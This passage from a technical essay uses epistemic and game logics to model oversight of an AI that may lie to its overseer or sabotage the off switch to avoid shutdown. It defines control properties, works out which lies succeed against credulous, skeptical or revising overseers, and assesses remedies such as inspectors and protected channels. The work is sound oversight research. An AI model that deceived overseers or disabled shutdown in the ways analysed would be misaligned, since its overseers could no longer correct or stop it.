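The players also have perfect recall. In a sequel on more general goals, Maubert and colleagues define this as remembering every observation so far and how many moves there have been. Their agents do not know one another's strategies, so even if this AI always says "not m", b would not discount the statement for that reason. For b to know such a strategy, the modeller has to build it into the initial worlds, for instance as an agent type.

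Play is turn-based because product update can carry out only one event at a time, whereas in ATL all agents move at once. Maubert and colleagues say that a concurrent version would first require a more general product, and leave this for later work. They also compare their games with Tiago de Lima's *alternating-time temporal dynamic epistemic logic* from 2014, which combines ability operators and action models in one language. De Lima's language can express that a controller has a winning strategy, but it has no uniform strategies, and the part he gives a decision procedure for cannot express that a player eventually reaches a goal.

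### When an algorithm can find a strategy

Whether an algorithm can determine if a winning strategy exists depends on the events. Maubert and colleagues distinguish these kinds:

- *Public actions* are events that every agent recognises when they happen. They may change facts.
- *Public announcements* are public actions that change no facts.
- *Propositional actions* may be secret, but their preconditions and postconditions mention only basic facts, never beliefs.

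The following table gives their results for reaching an epistemic goal, along with earlier results for planning, where there is no opponent. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and in EXPTIME if a computer can solve it in exponential time. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder.

| Who is looking for a strategy | Public announcements | Public actions | Propositional actions | All actions |
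|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner without opponents | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | Decidable | Undecidable |
| A controller | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Decidable | Undecidable |
| A team with uniform strategies | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable in general | Undecidable |

Public announcements are the easiest case because the game is short. Each announcement either deletes at least one world or gives nobody new information, so the number of useful announcements is at most the number of worlds. Public actions can keep changing facts forever, but they never add worlds to the part of the model that matters. With n worlds and k basic facts, at most (2^k + 1)^n different models can arise. For the two-world example with the facts m and *off*, the bound is 25, ignoring the record of whose turn it is.

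Secret events can make the model grow without limit. In the two-world example, one private message increased the number of worlds to three. If all the events are propositional, a controller's problem is still decidable, because the last event and the current facts determine which moves are possible next. The algorithm recovers what agents believe by comparing whole histories. For a goal that nests belief operators to depth k, the problem is in (k+1)-EXPTIME, which means the running time is at most a tower of k+1 exponentials.

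The problem is much harder for a team of two whose members have different information. In the game behind the undecidability proof, an opponent repeatedly feeds two bits into a simple machine. One teammate sees the first bit, the other sees the second, and each then feeds in a bit of their own without knowing what the other saw. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether the team can win. The problem becomes decidable if the team has *hierarchical information*, meaning that its members can be ordered so that each knows at least as much as the next.

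Planning is already undecidable if preconditions can contain a single belief operator and events can change facts. Models of deception can meet both conditions, because the precondition of a lie is B_a ¬φ and pressing the switch changes a fact. In 2019, it was still unknown whether planning with such preconditions is decidable when the facts stay fixed.

Maubert and colleagues extend the decidable cases to goals about the whole course of play. In one of their examples, drones patrol an area, and the goal is that at every moment, for each zone, some drone knows whether that zone is safe.

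| Events | Temporal goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional, with hierarchical information | All | Decidable |
| Public actions | All | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Public announcements | No "next" operator, and no temporal operator inside a belief | PSPACE-complete |

The last result also requires a fixed order of play and a single initial world.

That requirement affects which kind of ability the algorithm tests. The sequel corrects the way the 2019 algorithm enforced uniform strategies, and points out that no enforcement is necessary with public actions and one initial world, because every agent can then tell any two courses of play apart. But b may not know which world is the initial one. If the game starts only from the m-world, b has a winning strategy for off ↔ m, which is to press, even while unsure about m. This is the actual ability described in the last section, and b cannot identify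 the strategy that wins. To test whether b can identify a winning strategy, we must start the game from every world that b considers possible, which the 2EXPTIME result allows.

### Editing the game

Another group of logics keeps ATL's simultaneous moves and adds operators that change the game. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB). LAMB gives states names, and its operators can set a fact in a named state, redirect a transition from one named state to another, or add a state.

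Suppose the AI cuts the wire to the off switch in the running m-state r. This edit makes every transition from r in which b presses lead back to r. Afterwards ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off is false at r, since the system keeps running whether b presses or waits. LAMB can therefore represent the physical sabotage that made the last section's invariance proof inapplicable.

Model checking a LAMB formula is P-complete, as it is for ATL, so it can be done in polynomial time. It is NP-complete to decide whether some sequence of edits up to a given size makes a formula true, for example whether a small repair would restore ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off. Adding an operator for "whichever of these two edits takes place" makes model checking PSPACE-complete.

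Editing facts adds no expressive power to ATL with named states, but redirecting transitions does. Galimullin and colleagues compare two games in which two players can leave a state only together, by choosing the same move in one game and different moves in the other. No ATL formula distinguishes these games, because the same coalitions can bring about the same outcomes in both. Redirecting the transition for one particular pair of moves gives a single player control in the first game and changes nothing in the second.

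LAMB has no belief operator. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) starts from a similar idea and adds knowledge. Its logic ATL-D has operators that grant or remove agents' actions in all states that satisfy a condition, though an agent always keeps at least one action. In the epistemic version, ATEL-D, the operators also specify which agents learn whether the condition holds. Model checking is P-complete for ATL-D and Δ₂^P-complete for ATEL-D, the same as for the versions without the new operators.

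In their example, two robots have to carry an oxygen tank to a patient's room, and both must move in the same direction. They start in the salon. One robot cannot turn right, so they cannot reach the room in one step. Giving that robot the missing action everywhere does not help, because neither robot is sure where they are, so neither knows which way to go. But if the robot receives the action only in the salon, and both learn this condition, they also learn that they are in the salon and can go straight to the patient.

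Agents in ATEL-D always know which actions they have, so a change in an agent's abilities gives it information. This makes it hard to represent sabotage that the overseer does not notice. If the AI disables b's *press* action exactly where m is true, b is left with *wait* in the m-world. Under the definition, b can now distinguish that world from the not-m world, and so learns that m is true.

### Why lies do not fit

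The following comparison covers the logics above, with the two kinds of DEL game listed separately.

| Logic | What the operators or players choose from | Arrows | Can false beliefs arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and coalition announcement logic | Statements of what the speakers know | S5 | No |
| DEL games with a controller | A finite list of events | Any | Yes |
| DEL games between teams | A finite list of events | S5 | No |
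| LAMB and ATL-D | Edits to the game | None | Beliefs are absent |
| ATEL-D | Edits to the game and who learns of them | S5 | No |

Agents cannot have false beliefs in group and coalition announcement logic, because the models start in S5 and true announcements that delete worlds keep them there. In a DEL game between teams, the initial model and the action model are both S5. Every event therefore has a loop for the overseer b, which means b always considers the actual event possible, even when it is a lie. As a result, b can be unsure whether the AI is lying but cannot be deceived.

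ATEL-D rules out deception in another way. Its updates remove the arrows between states where the condition is true and states where it is false, so an update with condition ¬m has the same effect on b as one with condition m. In both cases, b learns whether m is true.

Dropping S5 affects more than the accessibility relations, because uniform strategies and hierarchical information also rely on it. Maubert and colleagues say in a footnote that the usual definition of a uniform strategy seems to make sense for KD45, though it would be "highly non-standard".

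Requiring uniform strategies does make sense for the running example. After the AI's lie, b's only arrow from the m-world leads to the not-m world, so a uniform strategy prescribes the same move in both. More generally, if b has an arrow from s to t in a KD45 model, transitivity and the euclidean property give b the same outgoing arrows at s and t. A uniform strategy therefore never requires b to act differently when b's beliefs are the same.

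Hierarchical information is more of a problem. Formally, it requires every arrow of the better-informed player to also be an arrow of the less-informed player. In a team of the inspector and the overseer b, the inspector has a loop at the m-world, but b has none there once the AI has deceived b. The condition then fails, and the theorem no longer applies, even though the inspector knows more than b in every ordinary sense.

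One way around this is to give b a separate equivalence relation for choosing moves, which links situations where b has observed the same things. If neither the goal nor any precondition mentions beliefs, b's belief arrows no longer matter and the existing theorem for teams applies. But the deception no longer matters either, because b's strategy must win from every situation b cannot tell apart from the actual one, whether or not the AI is lying. We can therefore use the theorem to work out what a suspicious overseer could achieve, but not to model one who has accepted the lie.

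### When the AI knows everything

The controller's half of the theory fares better, because the definitions and theorems there allow arbitrary arrows. If the AI knows which world is actual and sees every event, it can take the controller's place. The question then becomes whether it can reach a situation where, say,

m ∧ B_b ¬m ∧ ¬B_b ⊥

is true, so that b is wrong about the AI's goal but has consistent beliefs. An opponent who also sees everything, such as the inspector, can play the environment. The following results are new, but they use the existing proofs with little change.

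A lie told in a public statement is by definition not a public action, since b takes it for a truthful statement. But Maubert and colleagues note that their result for public actions extends to *separable* action models, where the preconditions of any two connected events exclude each other. The events *truth*, *lie* and *bluff* satisfy this if the speaker's beliefs are consistent, which one can add to the preconditions. Each old world then has at most one successor in the relevant part of the new model, so the model does not grow, and an algorithm can determine in exponential time whether the AI has a strategy. This covers lies about what other agents believe, as well as the cautious switch rule, written as a public action *press* with precondition ¬B_b ¬m.

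Deciding whether the AI can win is in PSPACE if all the moves are statements and the listeners are credulous. Each statement either deletes at least one arrow or leaves the model unchanged. If the model starts with r arrows, at most r + 1 models can occur in a single game, each with either side to move. The AI gains nothing by returning to an earlier position, so if it can win, it can win within 2(r + 1) moves. Exploring all games of that length takes polynomial memory. The same bound applies to skeptical listeners, because statements never add arrows for them either.

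Listeners who revise their beliefs can go back and forth between them, so their games have no such bound on length. But an upgrade only reorders the worlds, and storing an order takes polynomial memory, so the problem is in EXPTIME by the same argument as for public actions.

Secret events, such as a hidden message or a deleted warning, make the model grow, so the argument above fails. The theorem for propositional actions can still apply, even though the precondition of a lie, B_a ¬φ, mentions a belief. If the AI is right about all basic facts in every world, then B_a m and m are true in the same worlds, so the modeller can write the precondition for lying that "not m" as m. All the events are then propositional as long as the statements concern basic facts. The goal above has no nested belief operators, so it has depth 1, and the problem is in 2EXPTIME.

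If b suspects that the AI could be mistaken about its goal, the modeller can record the AI's opinion as a further basic fact. The cautious switch rule is harder to include because it depends on b's beliefs. The modeller can leave the rule out of the game and ask only whether the AI can cause the false belief that would stop b from pressing.

These results overestimate what a real AI could do, because it would not know everything its overseers do. An AI with partial information needs a uniform strategy, which chooses the same action in all situations the AI cannot distinguish. Even if some lie would succeed, the AI cannot rely on it without knowing which lie that is.

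### An operator for lying

A DEL game contains only the lies on the modeller's list, whereas the operators of group announcement logic range over every formula that the group could announce. The following operator does the same for lies and is new. For an AI a and a credulous listener b, ⟨¡_ab⟩φ means that a can bring about φ by telling b some lie. It is true at a world s if there is a formula ψ of ordinary epistemic logic such that:

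1. B_a ¬ψ is true at s, so a would be lying.
2. ¬B_b ¬B_a ψ is true at s, so b considers it possible that a is sincere.
3. φ is true at s after b has lost every arrow to a world where B_a ψ is false.

The other agents keep their arrows, as the inspector did earlier.

Without the second condition, the operator would be trivial. The AI could say "m and not m", which it disbelieves. A credulous b would then lose every arrow, so the AI could make b believe any formula.

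At the m-world of the running example, ⟨¡_ab⟩B_b ¬m is true, since the AI can use "not m" as the lie. ⟨¡_ab⟩B_b m is false, because the AI must disbelieve any lie it tells at the m-world, so every lie removes b's arrows to that world.

A finite model offers only finitely many different lies, even though there are infinitely many formulas. Merging worlds that no formula distinguishes leaves the truth of every formula unchanged, so we can assume that any two worlds differ on some formula. The AI's belief state at a world is the set of worlds it considers possible there. In a KD45 model, two belief states are either identical or have no world in common. Telling a lie then amounts to picking one or more belief states other than the actual one and claiming to be in one of them. The listener keeps only the arrows to worlds where that claim would be sincere. If there are n belief states, the AI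 has at most 2^(n−1) − 1 lies with different effects.

Suppose the AI has one of four goals and knows which, while b considers all four possible. The AI can tell seven different lies, one for each non-empty set of the three goals it doesn't have. It can also make a truthful statement that leaves b with any of the eight sets that include its actual goal. These fifteen sets are all the sets of goals that a consistent b could consider possible, so the AI can give b any consistent belief about its goal by choosing what to say.

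The AI has fewer options when b thinks it might be mistaken. Earlier we added a world x where m is true but the AI believes ¬m, and the lie "not m" then left b unsure about m. With the new operator, we can show that no other lie would have made b believe ¬m. The AI has only two belief states in that model, and its belief state at x is the same as at the not-m world. Whatever it says, b either keeps the arrows to both of these worlds or loses both, so ⟨¡_ab⟩B_b ¬m is false at the m-world.

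An algorithm can check a formula with this operator by trying the possible lies one at a time, reusing the same memory. Each nested operator requires one more copy of the model, so the whole check needs only polynomial space. The same argument works for the truthful operators ⟨G⟩ and ⟨[G]⟩, except that each speaker's choice must include her actual belief state.

The operator does not require a to know that a lie will succeed. In the riddle about consecutive numbers, Anne could not tell whether Bill would believe her. An ability that a can knowingly use requires the second and third conditions to hold, with the same ψ, at every world that a considers possible. This is the difference between having a successful strategy and being able to identify it, where the strategy is to say a single sentence.

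An axiom system would presumably start from the principle that if a particular lie leads to φ, then ⟨¡_ab⟩φ is true. The converse would need a rule with infinitely many premises, as it does for group announcements. A completeness proof would also have to solve the problem that the 2017 version failed to handle.

### Quantifiers that already include lies

Operators other than ⟨¡_ab⟩ can also quantify over untruthful updates. Van Ditmarsch surveys logics with formulas of the form "there is an update after which φ", which differ in the updates they quantify over. *Arbitrary public announcement logic* quantifies only over true announcements. Other logics quantify over action models, arrow updates (which specify the arrows to keep), or *refinements*.

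A refinement matches the worlds of a new model with worlds of the old one. Matched worlds have the same facts, and every arrow in the new model corresponds to an arrow in the old one, but some old arrows may be missing. Deleting some of b's arrows therefore always produces a refinement. If the logic does not require the new model to be S5, "there is a refinement after which b believes ¬m" is true at the m-world, and the AI's lie produces one such refinement. Likewise, a quantifier over arbitrary action models covers the action model with the events *truth*, *lie* and *bluff*.

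These quantifiers cover lies but do not distinguish them from other updates. The formula about refinements would also be true if the AI were honest and b had misread a display, or if no agent could cause the update. It therefore shows only that b could come to believe ¬m. To express that the AI can make b believe ¬m, we must add the speaker's precondition to the quantifier, as ⟨¡_ab⟩ does.

### Lying while somebody else speaks

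The operator ⟨¡_ab⟩ still doesn't require success *whatever the other agents say at the same time*, which is the part of coalition announcement logic that matters most for control. That logic combines simultaneous announcements into a conjunction, which causes no difficulty among truthful speakers because a conjunction of truths is true.

Suppose the AI says "not m" while the inspector says "m". The two-world model has no world where both speakers are sincere, so a credulous b loses every arrow and believes everything. If the definition allows inconsistent beliefs, the AI counts as able to make b believe ¬m whatever the inspector says. If the definition requires b's beliefs to stay consistent, the inspector can defeat any lie about m by telling the truth. Neither result seems a good description of an overseer who hears conflicting reports.

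Skeptical and revising listeners don't resolve the conflict either, because their responses depend on which statement came first, and here the statements are simultaneous. A simultaneous model needs another way to choose between the speakers, such as how plausible b finds it that each would lie. A turn-based game avoids this problem because someone always speaks first, but the modeller's choice of first speaker can then determine whether the lie works.

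## Control properties tested against a lying AI

"The overseer is in control" can mean several things, and a lie affects only some of them. The five properties below separate these meanings. They are new in this form, though most are similar to published properties. E is the AI's *repertoire*, the list of events it can cause, which always includes staying silent.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
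| P1 | The overseer can switch the system off. | ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off |
| P2 | The overseer can still do so whatever the AI does. | [e]⟨⟨b⟩⟩F off, for every e in E |
| P3 | Whatever the AI does, b has a move that works both in the actual world and in every world b considers possible. | [e](⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X(off ↔ m) ∧ B_b⟨⟨α_b⟩⟩X(off ↔ m)), for every e in E and some move α |
| P4 | The AI can never bring it about that m is true while b believes ¬m. | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(m ∧ B_b ¬m) |
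| P5 | If b follows a fixed switch rule, the system goes off whenever m is true. | [e](m → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X off), for every e in E |

P3 requires sound ability for the goal "off if and only if m". In P4, the AI's moves are events, as in a DEL game.

In P5, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ is the ability operator for a coalition with no members, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X off means that the system will be off at the next step whatever anyone chooses. Galimullin and colleagues use the same operator to express that, whatever their robots do, they take the oxygen tank somewhere warm only after reaching the patient. P5 also needs a switch rule, which determines when b presses. Under the *permissive* rule, b presses only if b believes m. Under the *cautious* rule, b presses unless b believes ¬m.

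The concept closest to P3 is *know-how*, the ability to achieve something by a strategy one can identify. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) has separate operators for what a coalition knows, what it has a strategy to achieve, and what it knows how to achieve. According to *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2017), van Benthem had already called such strategies "uniform" in 2001, and Jan Broersen studied a related notion of "knowingly doing" in 2008. These logics use knowledge, which is always true, so an agent who knows how to do something can do it. P3 uses belief, which can be false, so it must also require that the move actually works. P3's belief condition is close to the doxastic strategies of Jiang and Naumov.

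### One statement from the AI

In the running example, m is true and the credulous overseer b starts out unsure about m. The AI can stay silent, lie by saying "not m", or confess by saying "m". Any other statement it could make in the two-world model either has the same effect on b as one of these three options or leaves b with no arrows. The following table gives the result of these three options.

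| After the event, is it true that... | Silence | "Not m" | "M" |
|---|---|---|---|
| b can switch the system off? (P1, P2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b has a move that works in fact and in b's view? (P3) | No | No | Yes |
| b is free of the false belief ¬m? (P4) | Yes | No | Yes |
| the system goes off under the permissive rule? (P5) | No | No | Yes |
| the system goes off under the cautious rule? (P5) | Yes | No | Yes |

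A property holds only if its entry in every column is "yes", so P1 and P2 hold and the other three fail. P2 holds because no statement changes the facts or the available moves, which is the earlier invariance argument.

P3 and the permissive version of P5 fail even without a lie, because an AI that stays silent leaves b unsure. P4 and the cautious version of P5 fail because of the lie, and would hold if the AI could only stay silent or tell the truth. An overseer therefore has to worry about silence under the permissive rule and about false statements under the cautious one.

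### Adding the inspector

Suppose the inspector also speaks, and truthfully tells b that m. Both speakers address only b, so their own beliefs don't change. After hearing both, b applies the switch rule once. We already know what the three kinds of listener end up believing, so we only need to apply the rules.

| Overseer b | First speaker | Permissive: press if b believes m | Cautious: press unless b believes ¬m |
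|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | AI | Off | Still running |
| Credulous | Inspector | Off | Still running |
| Skeptical | AI | Still running | Still running |
| Skeptical | Inspector | Off | Off |
| Revising | AI | Off | Off |
| Revising | Inspector | Still running | Still running |

The system goes off in six of the twelve cases. The choice of rule makes no difference for skeptical and revising listeners, because b ends up with a definite and consistent belief about m. But it decides the outcome for the credulous listener, because b believes both m and ¬m.

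This reverses the usual relation between the rules. An overseer with consistent beliefs presses under the cautious rule whenever it would press under the permissive rule, and also when it is unsure. The cautious rule fails here because under it b does not press if b believes ¬m, and a collapsed overseer believes everything, including ¬m.

One repair is to treat the collapse itself as an alarm, so that b also presses on believing a contradiction:

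press if and only if ¬B_b ¬m ∨ B_b ⊥.

With this addition the system goes off in eight of the twelve cases. The addition has a precedent in the number riddle, where van Ditmarsch considers treating Bill's reply "That's a lie" as a truthful announcement of B_b ⊥. This formula is informative because it is true only where Bill has caught Anne lying. But van Ditmarsch points out that once the game allows this reply, Bill could also make it falsely.

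The results in the credulous rows also depend on b being certain that both speakers are right about m. If b thinks either speaker might be mistaken, the contradiction leaves b unsure instead of making b's beliefs collapse. The system then shuts down under the cautious rule and keeps running under the permissive one, the opposite of the results in the table.

### When b can act between statements

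The table assumes that b waits until both have spoken. b could instead apply the rule after each statement, with the system staying off once it is off. In that case, if the inspector speaks first, every kind of listener believes m at that point and presses under either rule, so the AI's later statement has no effect. If the AI speaks first, the outcomes are the same as in the table. The system then keeps running in only three of the twelve cases, all with the AI speaking first: the skeptic under both rules and the credulous listener under the cautious rule.

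Acting at once helps because a belief may not last, but a shutdown is permanent in this model. This also means that b cannot undo a shutdown caused by a false alarm.

Longer conversations follow simple patterns. Let the AI repeat "not m" and the inspector repeat "m", in any order and any number of times, and let b decide at the end:

- The skeptic sides with whoever spoke first.
- The reviser sides with whoever spoke last.
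- The credulous listener presses under the permissive rule if the inspector has spoken at least once, and under the cautious rule only if the AI has not spoken at all.

An AI therefore needs to send only one message, at any time before the decision, if its overseer is credulous and cautious, but it has to keep sending messages if the overseer is a reviser.

### Which properties imply which

The relations among P1 to P5 are clearest under some assumptions that fit the running example. The m-world is actual, b can only press or wait, and b believes that the switch works. Only b can turn the system off. The AI causes one event, after which b uses the switch rule once with consistent beliefs. Then:

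1. P3 is equivalent to P5 under the permissive rule.
2. P3 implies P5 under the cautious rule.
3. P5 under the cautious rule is equivalent to P2 and P4 together.
4. P2 implies P1.

For the first claim, suppose b has a move that works and that b believes works. Because m is true, the move must turn the system off, so it is pressing the switch. In every world b considers possible, pressing turns the system off, which counts as success only if m is true there. So b believes m and presses under the permissive rule. Conversely, if b turns the system off under the permissive rule, then b believes m and the switch works, so pressing is the move P3 requires.

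The second claim follows because a consistent overseer who believes m does not believe ¬m. The third holds because the cautious overseer presses at the m-world exactly when b does not believe ¬m, which P4 guarantees. Pressing then succeeds exactly when the switch still works, which P2 guarantees. The fourth holds because silence is in the repertoire.

No other implications hold between single properties. The following countermodels are enough to rule them all out.

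| What fails | Countermodel |
|---|---|
| P1 does not imply P2. | The AI can cut the wire to the switch. |
| P2 does not imply P3, P4 or P5. | The AI can say "not m" to a credulous b. |
| P4 does not imply P1, P2, P3 or P5. | The AI always confesses, but the wire was never connected. |
| P5 under the cautious rule does not imply P3 or P5 under the permissive rule. | The AI can only stay silent, so b is unsure and presses. |

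So P3 and the permissive version of P5 are the strongest properties under these assumptions. Neither P1 nor P4 implies any of the other properties. P1 is the property people are most likely to mean by "we can always turn it off".

Each assumption is needed. If b's beliefs can become inconsistent, P3 no longer implies P4. Suppose b believes m and the AI says "not m". A credulous b then has no arrows, meaning b considers no world possible, so "pressing works in every world b considers possible" is vacuously true. Pressing also works in fact, so P3 holds. But b now believes everything, including ¬m, and the cautious rule leaves the system running. To exclude this case, a designer should add ¬B_b ⊥ to P3, which requires b's beliefs to be consistent.

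If m is false in the actual world, P3 and P5 no longer imply P2. Suppose b knows that the AI pursues its assigned goal, and the AI cuts the wire. Waiting is the right move and b knows it, so P3 holds. P5 also holds, because it requires nothing when m is false. But b can no longer use the switch, so P2 fails. P2 seems worth checking separately, because an AI's goal may change after it has disabled the switch.

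When the AI lies to a revising overseer b and the inspector then speaks, b has a false belief between the lie and the inspector's statement. This violates P4, which requires that b never have a false belief, but P5 holds because the system is still switched off at the end. P4 is stricter than necessary if b has time to correct the belief.

The last countermodel gives b a third move, a *test button* that turns the system off exactly when m is true. After the lie, pressing this button works in fact, because m is true. It also works in b's view, because b expects the test to find nothing and leave the system running. P3 therefore holds even though the AI has completely deceived b. P4 still fails, and so does P5 under both rules, because b doesn't press anything under either rule. If b ran the test routinely instead, the system would go off whenever m is true, whatever b believed.

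### Keeping a secret and planting a falsehood

The failure of P5 under the permissive rule resembles opacity, a property from computer security. *Opacity Issues in Games with Imperfect Information* (2011) studies games in which one player sees everything and the other does not. Some positions are secret, and a play is *opaque* if the less informed player is never certain that the current position is secret.

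If the secret positions are those where m is true, the AI in an opaque play aims to keep b from ever knowing m. This is enough against a permissive overseer, who then never presses, but not against a cautious one, who presses when unsure.

The paper studies whether the fully informed player in such games can guarantee opacity, and whether the less informed player can force its violation. For the overseer b, the second problem is whether b can guarantee finding out that m is true. Both problems are EXPTIME-complete. When the less informed player is blindfolded, both are PSPACE-complete, and one of the players always has a winning strategy.

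Tabatabaei and Jamroga write a two-sided secrecy requirement as an ability. Their voter v should be able to vote for proposal A while the coercer c never learns how she voted:

⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(Voted ∧ V_A ∧ G ¬(K_c V_A ∨ K_c ¬V_A)).

V_A means that she voted for A, and K_c means that c knows what follows. A second formula requires the same when she votes against A. Both formulas are needed, because a coercer who could recognise only votes for A would infer a vote against A from failing to recognise one.

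A successful lie differs from a secret in this sense because it leaves the listener with a wrong answer rather than none. If we replace knowledge by belief and apply the formula to the AI, the secrecy test counts a successful lie as a leak, because b now believes ¬m. If we write P4 with knowledge instead of belief, it forbids m ∧ K_b ¬m, which is a contradiction, so every system passes. The epistemic safety goals of Maubert and colleagues, which put G ("always") in front of formulas about knowledge, have the same limitation. P4 fits their form well, as G ¬(m ∧ B_b ¬m), but their models do not allow the false belief it is meant to exclude.

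A goal for the overseer also needs rewording. Tabatabaei and Jamroga express that a worker can find out whether the coffee is good as ⟨⟨worker⟩⟩F(K_worker good ∨ K_worker ¬good). With belief in place of knowledge, the worker could satisfy this by believing a false rumour. For b and m, the formula should be

⟨⟨b⟩⟩F((m ∧ B_b m) ∨ (¬m ∧ B_b ¬m)),

together with the condition that b's beliefs are consistent.

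### What the AI's word alone cannot secure

P5 would hold if b always pressed, but the system would then shut down needlessly when m is false. The problem is to satisfy P5 without these shutdowns.

If b's only evidence is what the AI says, no rule based on b's beliefs does both. As shown earlier, b has the same beliefs after the lie "not m" as after an honest "not m", so any such rule gives the same instruction in both cases, and that instruction is wrong in one of them. This holds for all three kinds of listener.

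The overseer needs something that differs between the two worlds and that the AI cannot make the same. Van Ditmarsch's conditions for a successful lie suggest where to look. He proposes that a good precondition for a to lie successfully to b that φ is

B_a ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b ¬φ ∧ C_ab((B_a φ ∨ B_a ¬φ) ∧ ¬(B_b φ ∨ B_b ¬φ)).

The operator C_ab stands for common belief, meaning that a and b both believe something, both believe that they both believe it, and so on. The formula means that a believes φ is false, that b considers φ possible, and that the two commonly believe that a knows about φ and b does not. When φ is ¬m, all of this holds in the running example before anybody speaks, so the starting state is close to ideal for a liar.

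The lie can still succeed when one of these conditions fails. For example, a revising overseer who already believes m can still be persuaded to give up that belief. But the conditions correspond roughly to the available remedies, which are telling b about m before the AI does, no longer treating the AI as an authority on its own goal, or doing without its testimony.

### A channel the AI cannot write to

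Suppose b can read an instrument that shows whether m is true, and nothing the AI can do affects the reading. Suppose also that b ignores the AI's statements about m, which the model represents by giving b an arrow from every kind of statement to every other. Then b stays unsure about m while the AI talks and forms a correct belief on reading the instrument. P4 holds throughout, and P3 and both versions of P5 hold once b has the reading. The system goes off if and only if m is true.

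A protected channel is of little use unless b also ignores the AI. If b accepts "not m" before reading the instrument, the reading makes a credulous b's beliefs inconsistent, while a skeptical b rejects the reading and continues to believe the AI.

The modeller can represent the protection itself in ATL-D, a logic by Galimullin and colleagues for granting and revoking actions, by revoking the AI's action *write* in every state. Galimullin and colleagues connect such revocations to research on multi-agent systems in which norms prohibit certain actions. The basic version of ATL-D cannot represent beliefs, so it can express that the AI cannot write to the channel but not that b relies on the channel.

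The main drawback of this remedy is that somebody has to build the instrument. A protected log records what an AI did, so b has to infer the AI's goal from it, and that inference can go wrong in the ways described earlier. The overseer also loses what an honest AI could have contributed.

Control engineers face a similar problem when an attacker can falsify sensor readings. *On Decidability of Existence of Nonblocking Supervisors Resilient to Smart Sensor Attacks* (2020) concerns whether an algorithm can determine if a suitable controller exists. In that field, a *supervisor* is a program that permits or prevents events in a machine based on what it observes, and *nonblocking* means the machine can always finish its task. This requirement excludes supervisors that achieve safety by preventing everything. P5 has no such requirement, and a list of control properties should probably include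 one.

### An inspector at the right moment

The twelve-case table shows when an honest inspector is enough. The inspector has to speak first if b is a skeptic and last if b is a reviser. If b is credulous, the permissive rule works in either order.

Whoever arranges the inspection therefore needs to know how b handles contradictions, because a wrong guess is as bad as having no inspector. Suppose the inspector speaks last because b seems open to correction. If b is actually a skeptic, who rejects claims that contradict its existing beliefs, it will keep believing the AI's lie.

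It is also hard to guarantee that the inspector speaks first or last. An inspector who speaks last needs a way to cut off the AI's messages before b decides, since one more "not m" undoes the report. Speaking first means reaching b before the AI has said anything about its goal, when there may be little to inspect. If b presses as soon as the rule allows, the inspector no longer needs to speak last, but the skeptic's problem remains.

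The inspector can also be the one who lies. Suppose the AI pursues its assigned goal and truthfully says "not m", while the inspector falsely says "m". The overseer hears the same words as before and forms the same beliefs, because b's arrows and rankings do not depend on which world is actual. The table therefore also describes this case, but its six shutdowns are now needless. Every arrangement that lets an honest inspector stop a lying AI also lets a lying inspector stop an honest AI. This may be acceptable, since a needless shutdown will often do less damage than failing to stop a lying AI, but it gives the inspector power that someone else has to check.

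### Off unless cleared

The third remedy is to switch the system off unless b has a reason other than the AI's word to believe ¬m. The cautious rule differs because it accepts the AI's word as a reason. If b ignores what the AI says about m, b stays unsure and switches the system off, so the AI never runs. P4 and the cautious version of P5 then hold without an inspector or an instrument.

This comparison of the drawbacks uses the illustrative figures from the earlier probability example. Among 1,000 systems, m is true of 100. Every AI says "not m", and an inspector is right 95% of the time.

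| What b does | Systems with the wrong goal left running | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the AI | 100 | 0 |
| Follows the inspector | 5 | 45 |
| Presses if either of two independent inspectors says "m" | 0.25 on average | About 88 |
| Always presses | 0 | 900 |

A second inspector prevents 4.75 missed cases, nearly all of those remaining, but adds about 43 needless shutdowns, roughly doubling their number. On these figures, a second inspector is worth adding if a missed case is more than about nine times as bad as a needless shutdown. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the inspectors' errors are independent, but two inspectors who use the same method will tend to make the same mistakes.

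A needless shutdown can do harm, even if the overseer is willing to accept some loss for the sake of caution. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, models a human who has less information than the AI. In optimal play, even an AI that is assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. This does not happen when the human can observe everything. So an AI that avoids being switched off may still have the right goal, and always letting the less informed party decide can make outcomes worse.

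The paper also finds that limited communication between the human and the AI can make the AI defer less to the human, even though it narrows the information gap between them. The AI in this result shares the human's goals, so the result does not depend on lying. It suggests that more reporting from the AI to the overseer will not always strengthen control.

### Making the overseer part of the definition

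*Human Control* (2023) defines *shutdown instructability*, which is probably the closest published property to P5. It combines obedience to shutdown instructions with conditions called vigilance and caution. Vigilance roughly means that the human asks for a shutdown when one is called for. P2 concerns whether pressing the switch still works, while the switch rule and b's beliefs determine whether b is vigilant. A lie about m therefore removes b's vigilance without affecting the switch.

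*Human Control* compares this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires less human oversight but does less to preserve human autonomy. P5 does not distinguish the two, because an AI that switched itself off whenever m was true would satisfy it even if b were deceived and the switch did nothing. Requiring that b be the one who stops the system means adding P2, and also P4 or P3 if b is meant to understand why.

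Vigilance and caution also depend on what the human really values, because their definitions include the human's true utility function. P5 has the same difficulty, though less visibly, because it uses m. The modeller has to decide which goals count as wrong before checking any of the formulas.

The paper gives an algorithm that ensures shutdown instructability, provided the agent understands caution, vigilance and shutdown. However, an AI that understands vigilance well is also better placed to undermine it. Using the algorithm requires being able to choose how the agent behaves, whereas P1 to P5 are for people who cannot be sure what they have built.

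### Checking the properties

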